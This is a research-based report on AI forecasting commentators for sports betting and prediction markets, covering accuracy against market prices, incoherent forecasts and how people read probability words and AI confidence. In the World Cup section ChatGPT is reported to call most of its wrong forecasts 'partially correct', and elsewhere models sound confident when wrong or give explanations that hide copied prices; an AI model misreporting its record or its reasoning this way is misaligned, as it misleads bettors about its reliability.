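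AI models forecast much more accurately when they see the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. It scores accuracy on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. The typical gain between paired runs was about 16 points. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the price slightly less accurate.

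Two entries came close to beating the market by a statistically significant margin. Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 in Brier score, and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017, but each result would count as significant only if it were the only test. Both margins are large compared with the running example, in which a correct 60% forecast beats a 55-cent price by only 0.0025.

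Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi can fairly be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The superforecasters were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, although their result rests on just 57 questions from a single round. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped a leaderboard that uses largely the same questions as the analysis. The correction is meant to solve the problem of picking the leader of a large field and then testing it on the results that made it the leader.

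The reanalysis has other limits. Of the four sites, only Polymarket uses real money, so most of these "prices" are crowd forecasts that nobody could have bet money against. About half of the market questions were priced within five points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the price. The average forecaster did relatively better on questions priced near 50%, which are closer to the typical sports bet.

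ForecastBench also rescales its scores as more questions resolve. This lowered the superforecasters' published score on market questions from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. A commentator that quotes a ForecastBench score therefore has to give its date, and should add the score for copying the market price as of that date.

### Newer models against real-money prices

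The best evidence that AI can beat the market price comes from Gu and colleagues, who also tested 18 recent entries on Kalshi and Polymarket events. The entries covered 14 models, some with more than one prompt, and each forecast at least 600 events that have since resolved. Five entries had better Brier scores than the market, with 95% intervals for the difference that excluded zero: two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Eleven were significantly worse, including entries using GPT-5.4, Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K3 and one version of GPT-5.5 did not differ significantly from the market.

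Five of the 18 entries looked significantly better than the market, which is notable because fewer than one would be expected to by luck if all 18 were exactly as good as the market. But the leads were small, from 0.003 to 0.008, and the paper does not correct for multiple tests. A rough calculation from its published intervals suggests that only one entry, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, would remain significantly better after the correction that Dominus used.

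Model generation seems to matter. Of the 12 older entries the paper describes, only Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or slightly beat the market. Newer models have since superseded Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and may do better.

In simulated betting, the five successful entries made a profit of between 26% and 39% on the money staked. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets never moved them. One of the paper's five authors works for Kalshi's research arm. Results also depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5 made 17% with one prompt and lost 0.2% with another, though the two sets of events were not identical. A company that builds a commentator on a successful model therefore has to test its own product, including the prompt, rather than rely on the model's record.

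### Four chatbots at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) came closest to testing what an ordinary user does. The researchers used the consumer versions of four chatbots, with web search on, about 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches. Each chatbot gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money. The researchers settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5%.

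| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Return | Share of bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.4688 | – | – | – | – |
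| $100 on every favourite | – | 104 | $10,400 | +10.0% | 0% |

The Brier scores are higher than in earlier examples because they add up the errors on three outcomes. None of the chatbots scored better than the bookmakers' odds on this measure, but the best two were within 0.002 of them. Grok and Claude did very slightly better than the odds on a logarithmic score. Overall, three of the four chatbots seem to have been about as accurate as the bookmakers, and Gemini a little less accurate.

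The chatbots agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so the wide range of returns came mostly from how they bet. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, then bet against the favourite more than half the time and staked more when it was less confident. Favourites happened to win more often than their odds implied, which lowered Claude's returns and raised Grok's. Someone who bet $100 on every favourite, without using any AI, would have earned about the same return as Grok.

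Luck alone would typically move the return on 104 bets of this kind up or down by about eight percentage points, so the table can't show which chatbot gives the best betting advice. Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market was unprofitable for every model, but their own figures show a 33% profit for Grok on such bets. That profit comes from only five bets, so it is weak evidence either way.

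After each match, the researchers told the chatbots the score and asked them to assess their own forecasts. When ChatGPT had picked the wrong result, it labelled its forecast "incorrect" only 36% of the time and usually labelled it "partially correct". Gemini acknowledged 86% of its mistakes. A chatbot may therefore overstate its accuracy when a user asks how its past tips turned out, so companies should calculate the record from stored forecasts instead of letting the model describe it.

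### A season of betting and a month of trading

KellyBench, the simulated Premier League season from Grady and colleagues, tests models on a harder task. Each model started with a bankroll, past results, player statistics and old odds. It had to write its own forecasting software and bet through the 2023–24 season at odds with a margin of about 5.3%. Five models played the season five times each. GPT-5.4 did best, losing an average of 7.9% of its bankroll, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (11.2%), GLM-5 (51.6%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (66.0%) and Kimi K2.5 (89.6%). Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

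Poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers'. The models also failed to carry out their own plans. In seven runs, a model wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake and never used it. Kimi K2.5 did this in one run, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. GPT-5.4 acted more sensibly in one run, concluding from its results that it had no advantage over the odds and betting pennies for the rest of the season.

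A human with two years' experience of football models took a week to build a system that made 5.1% over the same season. The system placed only 39 bets, and its own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so its profit is slight evidence that the odds could be beaten. The test covered a single season, provided no live news and used rather unfavourable odds. It also required at least one bet on every matchday, although a commentator's best advice will often be not to bet.

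The live trial by Gu and colleagues had a better result. They gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, software collected prices, got probabilities from the model and adjusted its holdings. The trial excluded some kinds of market, including bets on whether a public figure would say a particular word, because language models had forecast these badly. The account ended with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%.

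Leaving out the three best and three worst trades reduces the return to 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. The trial shows that an AI trader can make money after fees on a small account over a month, but it is little guide to results in a second month or with $20,000. The paper warns against treating the trial as trading advice. The software also traded quite unlike a user acting on one tip, since it traded in 129 markets and kept revising its positions.

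Some companies claim far more. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. No audit supports the figure, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results. Still, the claim isn't absurd, because the company, Preseen, does well in public tournaments, and a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes that no human would bother to look for. The founder said he couldn't repeat the result because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals were competing for the rest. If so, the profits came from trading mispriced contracts before others did, and a user who bets on a chatbot's answer is likely to trade after such bots have.

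Market size also matters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compared Kalshi's prices in the 2024 US elections with forecasts from conventional statistical models based on polls. In the national presidential race, the main uncapped markets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, and the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Trading on those models against Kalshi would have lost money in every group of presidential contests and roughly broken even in the Senate races. The exception was 24 House races, where FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241 and trading on it would have been profitable.

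These results come from one election, in which the markets had favoured the eventual winner more than the polls did, and Kalshi supplied data for the study. The contrast is still plausible. The House contracts opened six days before the vote and attracted less than $250,000 in total, so few traders had corrected the prices. A commentator is more likely to beat the price in markets like these, but there is less money to win.

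### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

An AI commentator needs about a thousand results to show that its forecasts are more accurate than market prices, but some errors are visible before a match starts. One such error is incoherence, which means that the forecasts break the rules of probability. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her team has a 60% chance of winning its semi-final. She asks about the opponent in a new conversation and gets 47%. One of the two teams must go through, so the probabilities should total 100%, but they add up to 107%.

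The traditional measure of incoherence is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Someone who treated the chatbot's numbers as fair prices would pay 60 cents for one contract and 47 cents for the other. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she would lose 7 cents whatever happened, and the size of that loss measures how incoherent the forecasts are. Dutch books are much older than AI. Grady and colleagues note that Ramsey and de Finetti used them to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

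The certain loss also implies a minimum error for the chatbot. Its two answers add up to 107%, so at least one must be wrong by 3.5 points or more, which exceeds the user's three-point edge after fees. The chatbot's answer about the opponent implies a 53% chance for her own team. Averaging that with the original 60% gives 56.5%, which is below her full cost of 57 cents, so the extra question removes the case for the bet.

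A company could run this check automatically by asking the commentator about both sides of every contract before publishing a number. It could also check related events, because a team can't be more likely to win the tournament than to reach the final. A commentator that converts bookmakers' odds into probabilities has to remove the bookmaker's margin first, or the probabilities will add up to more than 100% and fail the check.

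Prices on an exchange can be incoherent too. Gu and colleagues describe Kalshi contracts on rainfall in Dallas in January 2026 whose prices implied that more than three inches was likelier than more than two, which is impossible. Gemini 3 detected the error, checked the weather data and estimated a 22% chance of more than two inches, when that contract cost 98 cents. Less than two inches fell. Gu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate an unusually large success, but it shows that incoherence can reveal a bad price as well as a bad forecast.

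Passing the coherence test is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A chatbot would pass if it gave every team a 50% chance in every match, or if it copied its probabilities from a coherent market.

### Forecasts copied from the price

Many AI forecasts are very close to market prices. The World Cup chatbots' probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. On ForecastBench, Dominus found 77 forecasters with correlations above 0.95, and one of the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had already cited a model with a correlation of 0.994 when it disputed the parity claim.

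A close match between a system's forecast and the market price doesn't prove that the system copied the price. Two forecasters who read the same news should often agree, and any competent forecaster will be close to a price of 1% or 99%. People also use prices, as when one superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Readers can't rely on a system's explanation to show where its number came from, either. Gemini mentioned the betting market in only 12% of its World Cup forecasts and wrote mostly about attack, defence and form, but its probabilities followed the odds closely.

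For someone who only wants to know what will probably happen, a copied market price is a good answer, and often better than the chatbot's own estimate. It can also help a bettor on a different market, because Kalshi's price may show that a sportsbook's odds are poor. But it gives a bettor on Kalshi no information she can't already see. If a contract costs 55 cents, and a chatbot looks up that price and answers "about 55%" with two paragraphs on the team's recent form, she may mistake the answer for independent confirmation of the price.

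A commentator that always repeated Kalshi's current price would be exactly as accurate as Kalshi, and could truthfully advertise an impressive record. That record would be useless to Kalshi's customers, whose bets depend on the cases where a commentator's forecast differs from the price.

A commentator that disagrees with the market price should name the fact behind the disagreement. In April 2026, Kalshi traders gave the US president about a 66% chance of signing an executive order between the 19th and the 25th. In the live trial, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 31%. Its stated reason was that the order in the news that week dated from 18 April, one day too early to count, and that traders had probably confused the dates. The president signed no orders that week, and the software made $19.23 on the market. A single win is weak evidence about the model's accuracy, but a user could have checked the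 order's date before deciding whether to bet.

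## Studies of probability words

A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "likely", that a speaker uses in place of a number. A user who hears that her team is "likely" to win has to turn the word into a probability before she can compare it with a 55-cent price. Psychologists have studied this step for more than half a century, and they find that the probabilities readers assign to the same word differ by tens of percentage points, which is more than the user's three-point edge in the running example.

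### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent answered about 65%, which startled the man, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

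Kent and a colleague responded with a chart of five bands. "Probable" or "likely" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible" for events that mattered but whose odds nobody could estimate. On this chart, the chatbot's 60% falls at the top of the "about even" band, below the range for "likely".

The chart never became standard, because many of Kent's colleagues ignored it or objected to it. Other organisations have since adopted charts that start "likely" at different probabilities. NATO starts it at 60%, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the European Food Safety Authority start it at 66% (Teigen, 2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*). US intelligence agencies start it at 55% (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). The chatbot's forecast would count as "likely" on the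 NATO and US charts but not on the other two.

Teigen also points out that such charts assume an event either happens or doesn't. A football match that can end in a draw has three outcomes. If a home win has a 45% chance, a draw 28% and an away win 27%, a commentator can truthfully call the home win "the most likely result". A user who remembers only the word "likely" will badly overestimate the chance of a home win.

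### How far readings spread

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. The paper also found that adding "very" to an expression roughly halves its distance from the end of the scale.

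People can disagree widely about what a probability word means even when the average reading is stable. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of laypeople. "Likely" averaged 72% and "very likely" 84%, close to the 86% that the rule predicts. But individual readings of "unlikely" ranged from 0 to 85%. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which "possible" covered anything from 17% to 89%.

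| Word | Average reading (Andreadis and colleagues) | Lowest and highest study averages | Spread among individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 72% | 66% and 94% | standard deviation of 13 points (Wintle and colleagues) |
| possible | 43% | 37% and 62% | 17% to 89% (Ulmer and colleagues) |
| unlikely | 18% | 13% and 27% | 0 to 85% (Andreadis and colleagues) |

How people interpret "likely" also depends on the subject. Wintle and colleagues found that it meant 73% on average in sentences from intelligence reports, about the same as in health. An earlier climate study they cite found an average of 54%.

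The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to interpret a given word fairly consistently, although some studies contradict this. If the finding holds, a user who takes "likely" to mean a higher probability than the commentator intended will tend to make the same mistake on every bet, so her mistakes won't cancel out.

### What a misread "likely" costs

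Suppose the chatbot estimates 60%, tells the user that her team is "likely" to win, and she reads the word as 72%, the pooled average. At her full cost of 57 cents, the Kelly stake rises from 7.0% of her bankroll to 0.15/0.43, or 34.9%. With a $1,000 bankroll, that is a $349 bet instead of a $70 one.

That is enough to make her lose money over time even if the forecast is good. At the larger stake, a win multiplies her bankroll by 1.26 and a loss multiplies it by 0.65. If she makes ten such bets and wins six, the expected number if the 60% forecast is correct, her $1,000 shrinks to about $730. The same results at the 7% stake would leave her with about $1,019.

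A misread word can also reverse the advice. If the contract costs 65 cents plus the 2-cent fee, a 60% forecast is a reason not to buy. A user who reads "likely" as 72% expects to gain 5 cents per contract, but by the chatbot's estimate she will lose 7 cents on average. If she reads it as 54%, as the average participant in the climate study did, she won't buy even the 55-cent contract.

These figures illustrate the size of the error but don't predict behaviour, because few casual bettors calculate a Kelly stake and participants in the experiments gave numbers rather than placing bets. Still, anyone who bets more when they feel surer will make a similar mistake. Knowing the official definition wouldn't help much, because NATO's "likely" runs from 60% to 90%, and across that range the Kelly stake at a price of 57 cents goes from 7% to 77% of the bankroll.

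### Base rate, severity and direction

Ulmer and colleagues summarise experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was a common one. The base rate, meaning how often such events happen in general, influenced how they read the phrase. This can mislead bettors. When a chatbot calls a dominant team "likely" to win, it has presumably already allowed for the team's record. A bettor who reads "likely" as 80% because the team usually wins is therefore counting that record twice.

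The evidence is mixed on whether an event's severity changes how people interpret probability words. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia. This may be because doctors sometimes soften bad news and listeners correct for this. But Andreadis and colleagues found small differences in the opposite direction. People put "common" at 43% on average for severe health events and 50% for mild ones, and "rare" at 10% and 14%. The margins of error overlap, so severity may not change the meaning of these words much.

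A phrase's direction seems to matter more for what people do. Teigen explains that probability phrases draw attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. "A small chance" and "doubtful" can both describe a team's 20% probability of winning, but the first makes a reader think of reasons why the team might win, and the second of reasons why it won't. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that it had "some possibility" of working as when they read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group gave the two phrases the same numerical probabilities.

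An assistant that tells users every long shot has "a chance" may steer them towards the bet without ever misstating a probability. A sportsbook would benefit from that wording, and no calibration test would detect it. Giving numbers doesn't entirely remove the problem, because people also find a "chance of success" more attractive than the equivalent "chance of failure".

Even the grammar of a sentence can change the probability people state. Teigen describes research in which people would say, for instance, "I am 70% certain" that a competitor would win a race, but give the same outcome 60% when the sentence began with "it is". A chatbot that tells one user "I'm 70% sure" and another "there's a 60% chance" could be giving them the same forecast. The ten-point difference is more than three times the edge in the running example.

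### Putting the number beside the word

The climate panel publishes a table defining its probability words, so its reports are good for testing whether definitions help. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 people read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values it might have meant. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the panel's table whenever they liked. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each word, which was the panel's own range for one group and a narrower range for the other.

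Access to the table helped only a little. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90%, but a quarter of participants took it to mean less than 70%. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Putting a range beside the word reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. It also narrowed the gap between readers' lowest and highest values for "likely" from 30 points to 23.

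For "likely", the gap narrowed only in the group that saw the tighter range. It was 19 points in that group and 32 points among people who saw the panel's own, very broad range, which was no better than seeing no number. Putting a numerical range beside the word seems to make readers' interpretations more precise only if the range is reasonably narrow.

The broader findings hold across languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers reduced the error. The numbers also made readings more alike across languages, which is useful for a chatbot with users in many countries. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, also tried redefining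 the words to fit ordinary usage. Among Australian and British readers, this raised the share of readings that fell within the definitions from 26% to around 40%.

Readers interpret a probability word more accurately when its numerical range appears beside it. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 people to four versions of the same intelligence statements, then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with a link to a table of definitions, 40% with a pop-up when the reader hovered over the word, and 66% with the range in brackets after the word. Fewer than half of the people given the link or the pop-up ever used it, even though the researchers had told them it was there. If a betting app defines "likely" on a help page, most of its users will probably never see the definition.

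These experiments added numbers to words but didn't test whether the words were still useful. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people an intelligence forecast as a word, as a numerical range, or as both. The range alone produced as much agreement as the combination, and both did better than the word alone. The test somewhat favours numbers, because someone who has just read "60%–90%" can repeat it when asked what the analyst meant. Still, a bettor needs to finish reading with the same number the forecaster had in mind.

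If a commentator uses both a word and a number, the order matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what could happen, as they did when they saw only the word. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

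### How language models read the words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, ten times each. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ranked the expressions in the same order as the people in the studies Mosteller and Youtz pooled, and mostly gave similar numbers.

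The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average combines two groups, one that reads the word as close to zero and one that reads it as close to 50%, and the models' answers resemble the second group's. A user from the first group who reads "it's possible they'll win" in a chatbot's answer could therefore infer a probability about 40 points lower than the chatbot would give.

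The models also assigned slightly higher probabilities than people did to other words, and there is weak evidence that the gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely". The models were more consistent than people about "likely" and "unlikely", whose probabilities should add up to about 100% because they are opposites. The models' averages added up to 96%, and the human averages to 85%.

In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. Leading models were generally consistent, but a few models did no better than chance. Such errors could cost money if one AI system trades on a market summary written by another.

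These tests used words in isolation. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that when an expression appears in a sentence, models assign it a higher probability if they believe the statement than if they disbelieve it. People do this too, but much less.

A user might paste in a column that calls her team "likely" to win and ask a chatbot what probability the columnist means. If the chatbot already favours the team, its answer will tend to be too high, and she may think that two independent sources agree. Petridis and colleagues deliberately left out such context, so their results probably overstate how closely models and people agree in ordinary use.

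### Whether a model's wording tracks its uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to each word it could write next, and researchers can use these internal probabilities to measure its uncertainty about an answer. The confidence it states in words or numbers is a separate output and often differs from these probabilities. Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that stated confidence was less reliable than the internal probabilities and more likely to be too high.

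A model's uncertainty words carry some information about whether its answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer science, medical and mathematics questions using such words. They converted the words to numbers with a table of 115 expressions based on human ratings, then checked whether the models expressed more doubt about their wrong answers than their right ones. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's words outperformed two standard measures of uncertainty, one calculated from internal probabilities and the other from how much repeated answers differed.

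In the eighth combination, GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems, the wording did worse than chance, so the model tended to sound more confident when it was wrong. Ulmer and colleagues found the same inconsistency in five commercial models. The match between confident or hedging phrases and correctness ranged from perfect to completely reversed, and calibration errors reached 44%. Newer models may do better, and questions with known answers differ from forecasts. But users can't tell which kind of case they are in, so they can't safely treat a chatbot's "likely" or "probably" as a measure of its internal state.

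One remedy is to measure uncertainty from the model's internal probabilities instead of its choice of words. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) adds up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. In a medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. Rewording the prompt changes these to 20% and 40%, but the total for an urgent response is still 60%. Dixon then adjusts the totals using separate test cases, because the probability that a model uses a phrase can differ from the probability of the event it describes.

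Estimates made this way did better than the confidence figures the models printed, in a test of two models on market text compiled from Federal Reserve data. The estimates changed little when Dixon paraphrased the prompt, but the order of the evidence still affected them. Someone using a chat app can't see these internal probabilities, but the company that runs it often can. The company could calculate and test a number first, then use a fixed rule to choose any accompanying word, so that "likely" would at least mean the same thing each time.

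### Words, numbers or both

The best argument for words is that they don't imply false precision. If a chatbot's forecast changes when a user rewords her question, it isn't reliable to the nearest percentage point, and a bare "60%" might suggest that it is. Words are also easier to produce and more natural in conversation. Kent called the colleagues who resisted his chart "poets", but conceded that they had one good point: many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it.

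Teigen describes a "communication preference paradox", in which speakers prefer to use words and listeners prefer to receive numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Forecasters can get used to giving numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability words for eight years. Its analysts objected at first, partly because numbers might look like the result of a scientific calculation, but came to accept them.

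Vague wording is also a poor way to express doubt about a number, because it adds the reader's error in interpreting the word to the forecaster's own error. If a chatbot's estimates are typically off by 5 points, replacing them with "likely" adds a spread of about 13 points between readers' interpretations. A range such as "55–65%" shows the doubt without adding that spread. Rounding also shows doubt, to a lesser extent. Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to treat multiples of five as approximate, so "about 60%" suggests less precision than "61.3%".

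The experiments that support giving both a word and a number mostly show that adding a number to a word helps. Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that adding a word to a number does little for accuracy, though some readers like it. Bettors probably need the word less than patients or readers of climate reports do, since they have to compare the forecast with the number already on the contract. If a commentator also wants a phrase, it should come after the number and be no stronger. "About 60%, a little better than even" meets both conditions, whereas "likely (60%)" starts with a word that the average reader takes to mean 72%.

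## Experiments on displaying AI confidence

A user who reads "60%" doesn't have to interpret a word like "likely", but she still has to decide how much to trust the number. Most experiments on this question use an AI that answers questions and attaches a confidence score, its stated probability that the answer is right. A 60% forecast that her team will win is also a confidence score, with "her team will win" as the answer. A label such as "low confidence" beside the 60% is different because it expresses doubt about the number itself.

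*Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, leaves the question of how audiences use AI forecasts to future research. The evidence therefore comes from other tasks, and the closest to betting is a laboratory game played for small amounts of money.

### Bets on an AI's answers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed each participant 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. Participants judged whether each answer was right, staked between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and learned the result immediately. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time in ordinary rounds. The researchers made up the questions because participants in an earlier version had looked up the answers to real ones.

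One group saw only ordinary rounds. A second group had ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more ordinary ones. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Within the second group, the average bet fell by 1.4 cents after the five errors, which is less than the gap between the groups. In later rounds, the second group earned 4.0 cents per question and the first group earned 5.2 cents.

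A third group saw five correct answers with confidence scores of 10–40%. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards. Understating confidence therefore cost users nearly as much money as overstating it, though it damaged their trust less.

The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Change in average bet | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Later earnings per question |
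|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 87% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 84% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 86% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 80% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 72% | 2.9 cents |

With more than five errors, bets stopped falling but earnings kept falling, probably because people had become worse at telling which answers were right. When the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Users may therefore put less trust in a commentator's football forecasts if it is badly overconfident about elections.

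The game was much more predictable than sport, however. In ordinary rounds, right answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers had scores between 20% and 55%. Every answer above 55% was right until the five confident errors. In football, perfectly calibrated 60% forecasts fail four times in ten, and a series of 60 such forecasts has about a 30% chance of including five failures in a row. Users who react to that run as the participants did would lose trust in a good commentator because of bad luck.

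### Learning to correct an overconfident AI

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they get quick, clear feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each watch 50 displays of moving dots and judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. After every judgement, participants learned whether they were right, and they earned a cent if they were.

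One group of participants used an overconfident AI, whose answers were more likely to be right than wrong only when its confidence was above 75%. In the first ten rounds, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers and judged it correctly 55% of the time. By the last ten, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and judged it correctly 87% of the time. People with an underconfident AI also learned to correct for it. Another group used an AI that was right more often when its confidence was low, and 44% of these participants were still below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds.

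Without feedback, most people don't notice that an AI is overconfident. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. That group accepted wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the group with the calibrated AI. The AI's help raised the overconfident group's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the calibrated group's by 12.

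The researchers then ran the experiment with another 126 people, told them whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and gave them feedback on every practice question. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their results did not improve overall. This may differ from Li and Steyvers's result because the people looking at photographs had their own opinions to rely on, as bettors usually do. If a company knows its forecasts are eight points too high, correcting them will probably help users more than disclosing the bias and leaving users to adjust.

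Bettors probably can't learn as quickly as Li and Steyvers's participants, because the feedback bettors get is much noisier. In that experiment, someone who had fully learned the AI's pattern could judge it correctly 97% of the time. But a bettor who knows that a team has a 60% chance of winning will still be wrong 40% of the time if she predicts a win.

Suppose a commentator's 60% forecasts come true only 52% of the time. After 50 of them, a user should expect 26 wins instead of 30, but about one time in six she will see 30 or more and have no reason to suspect a problem. It takes about 150 results for an eight-point gap to reach two standard errors. Pew Research Center found a typical rate of 46 trades in six weeks. At that rate, she would need more than four months to collect 150 results, even if every trade followed one of the commentator's 60% forecasts.

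Feedback on bets can also be slow, since a contract on an election may take months to settle. Li and Steyvers list delayed or missing feedback among the limits of their experiment, and expect it to make learning harder.

Fast learning can even be harmful when results are noisy. Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which each result shifts a person's trust by a fraction of the surprise. With the overconfident AI, that fraction was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. The model measures trust in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If a user takes a 60% forecast at face value and her team loses, the surprise is 0.6. Her trust falls by 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.28, and she will read the next 60% as about 53%. That is below her full cost of 57 cents, so one loss would put her off an identical bet. People may adjust more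 slowly when they know that luck is involved, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

The company that runs a commentator is in a better position to learn, because it can collect the results of every forecast the system has given to any user. It can then correct the forecasts, or at least publish the record.

### Confidence without a number

Chatbots often give an opinion and an explanation without a probability, so users have to infer how sure the system is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. Across their experiments, 301 participants read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

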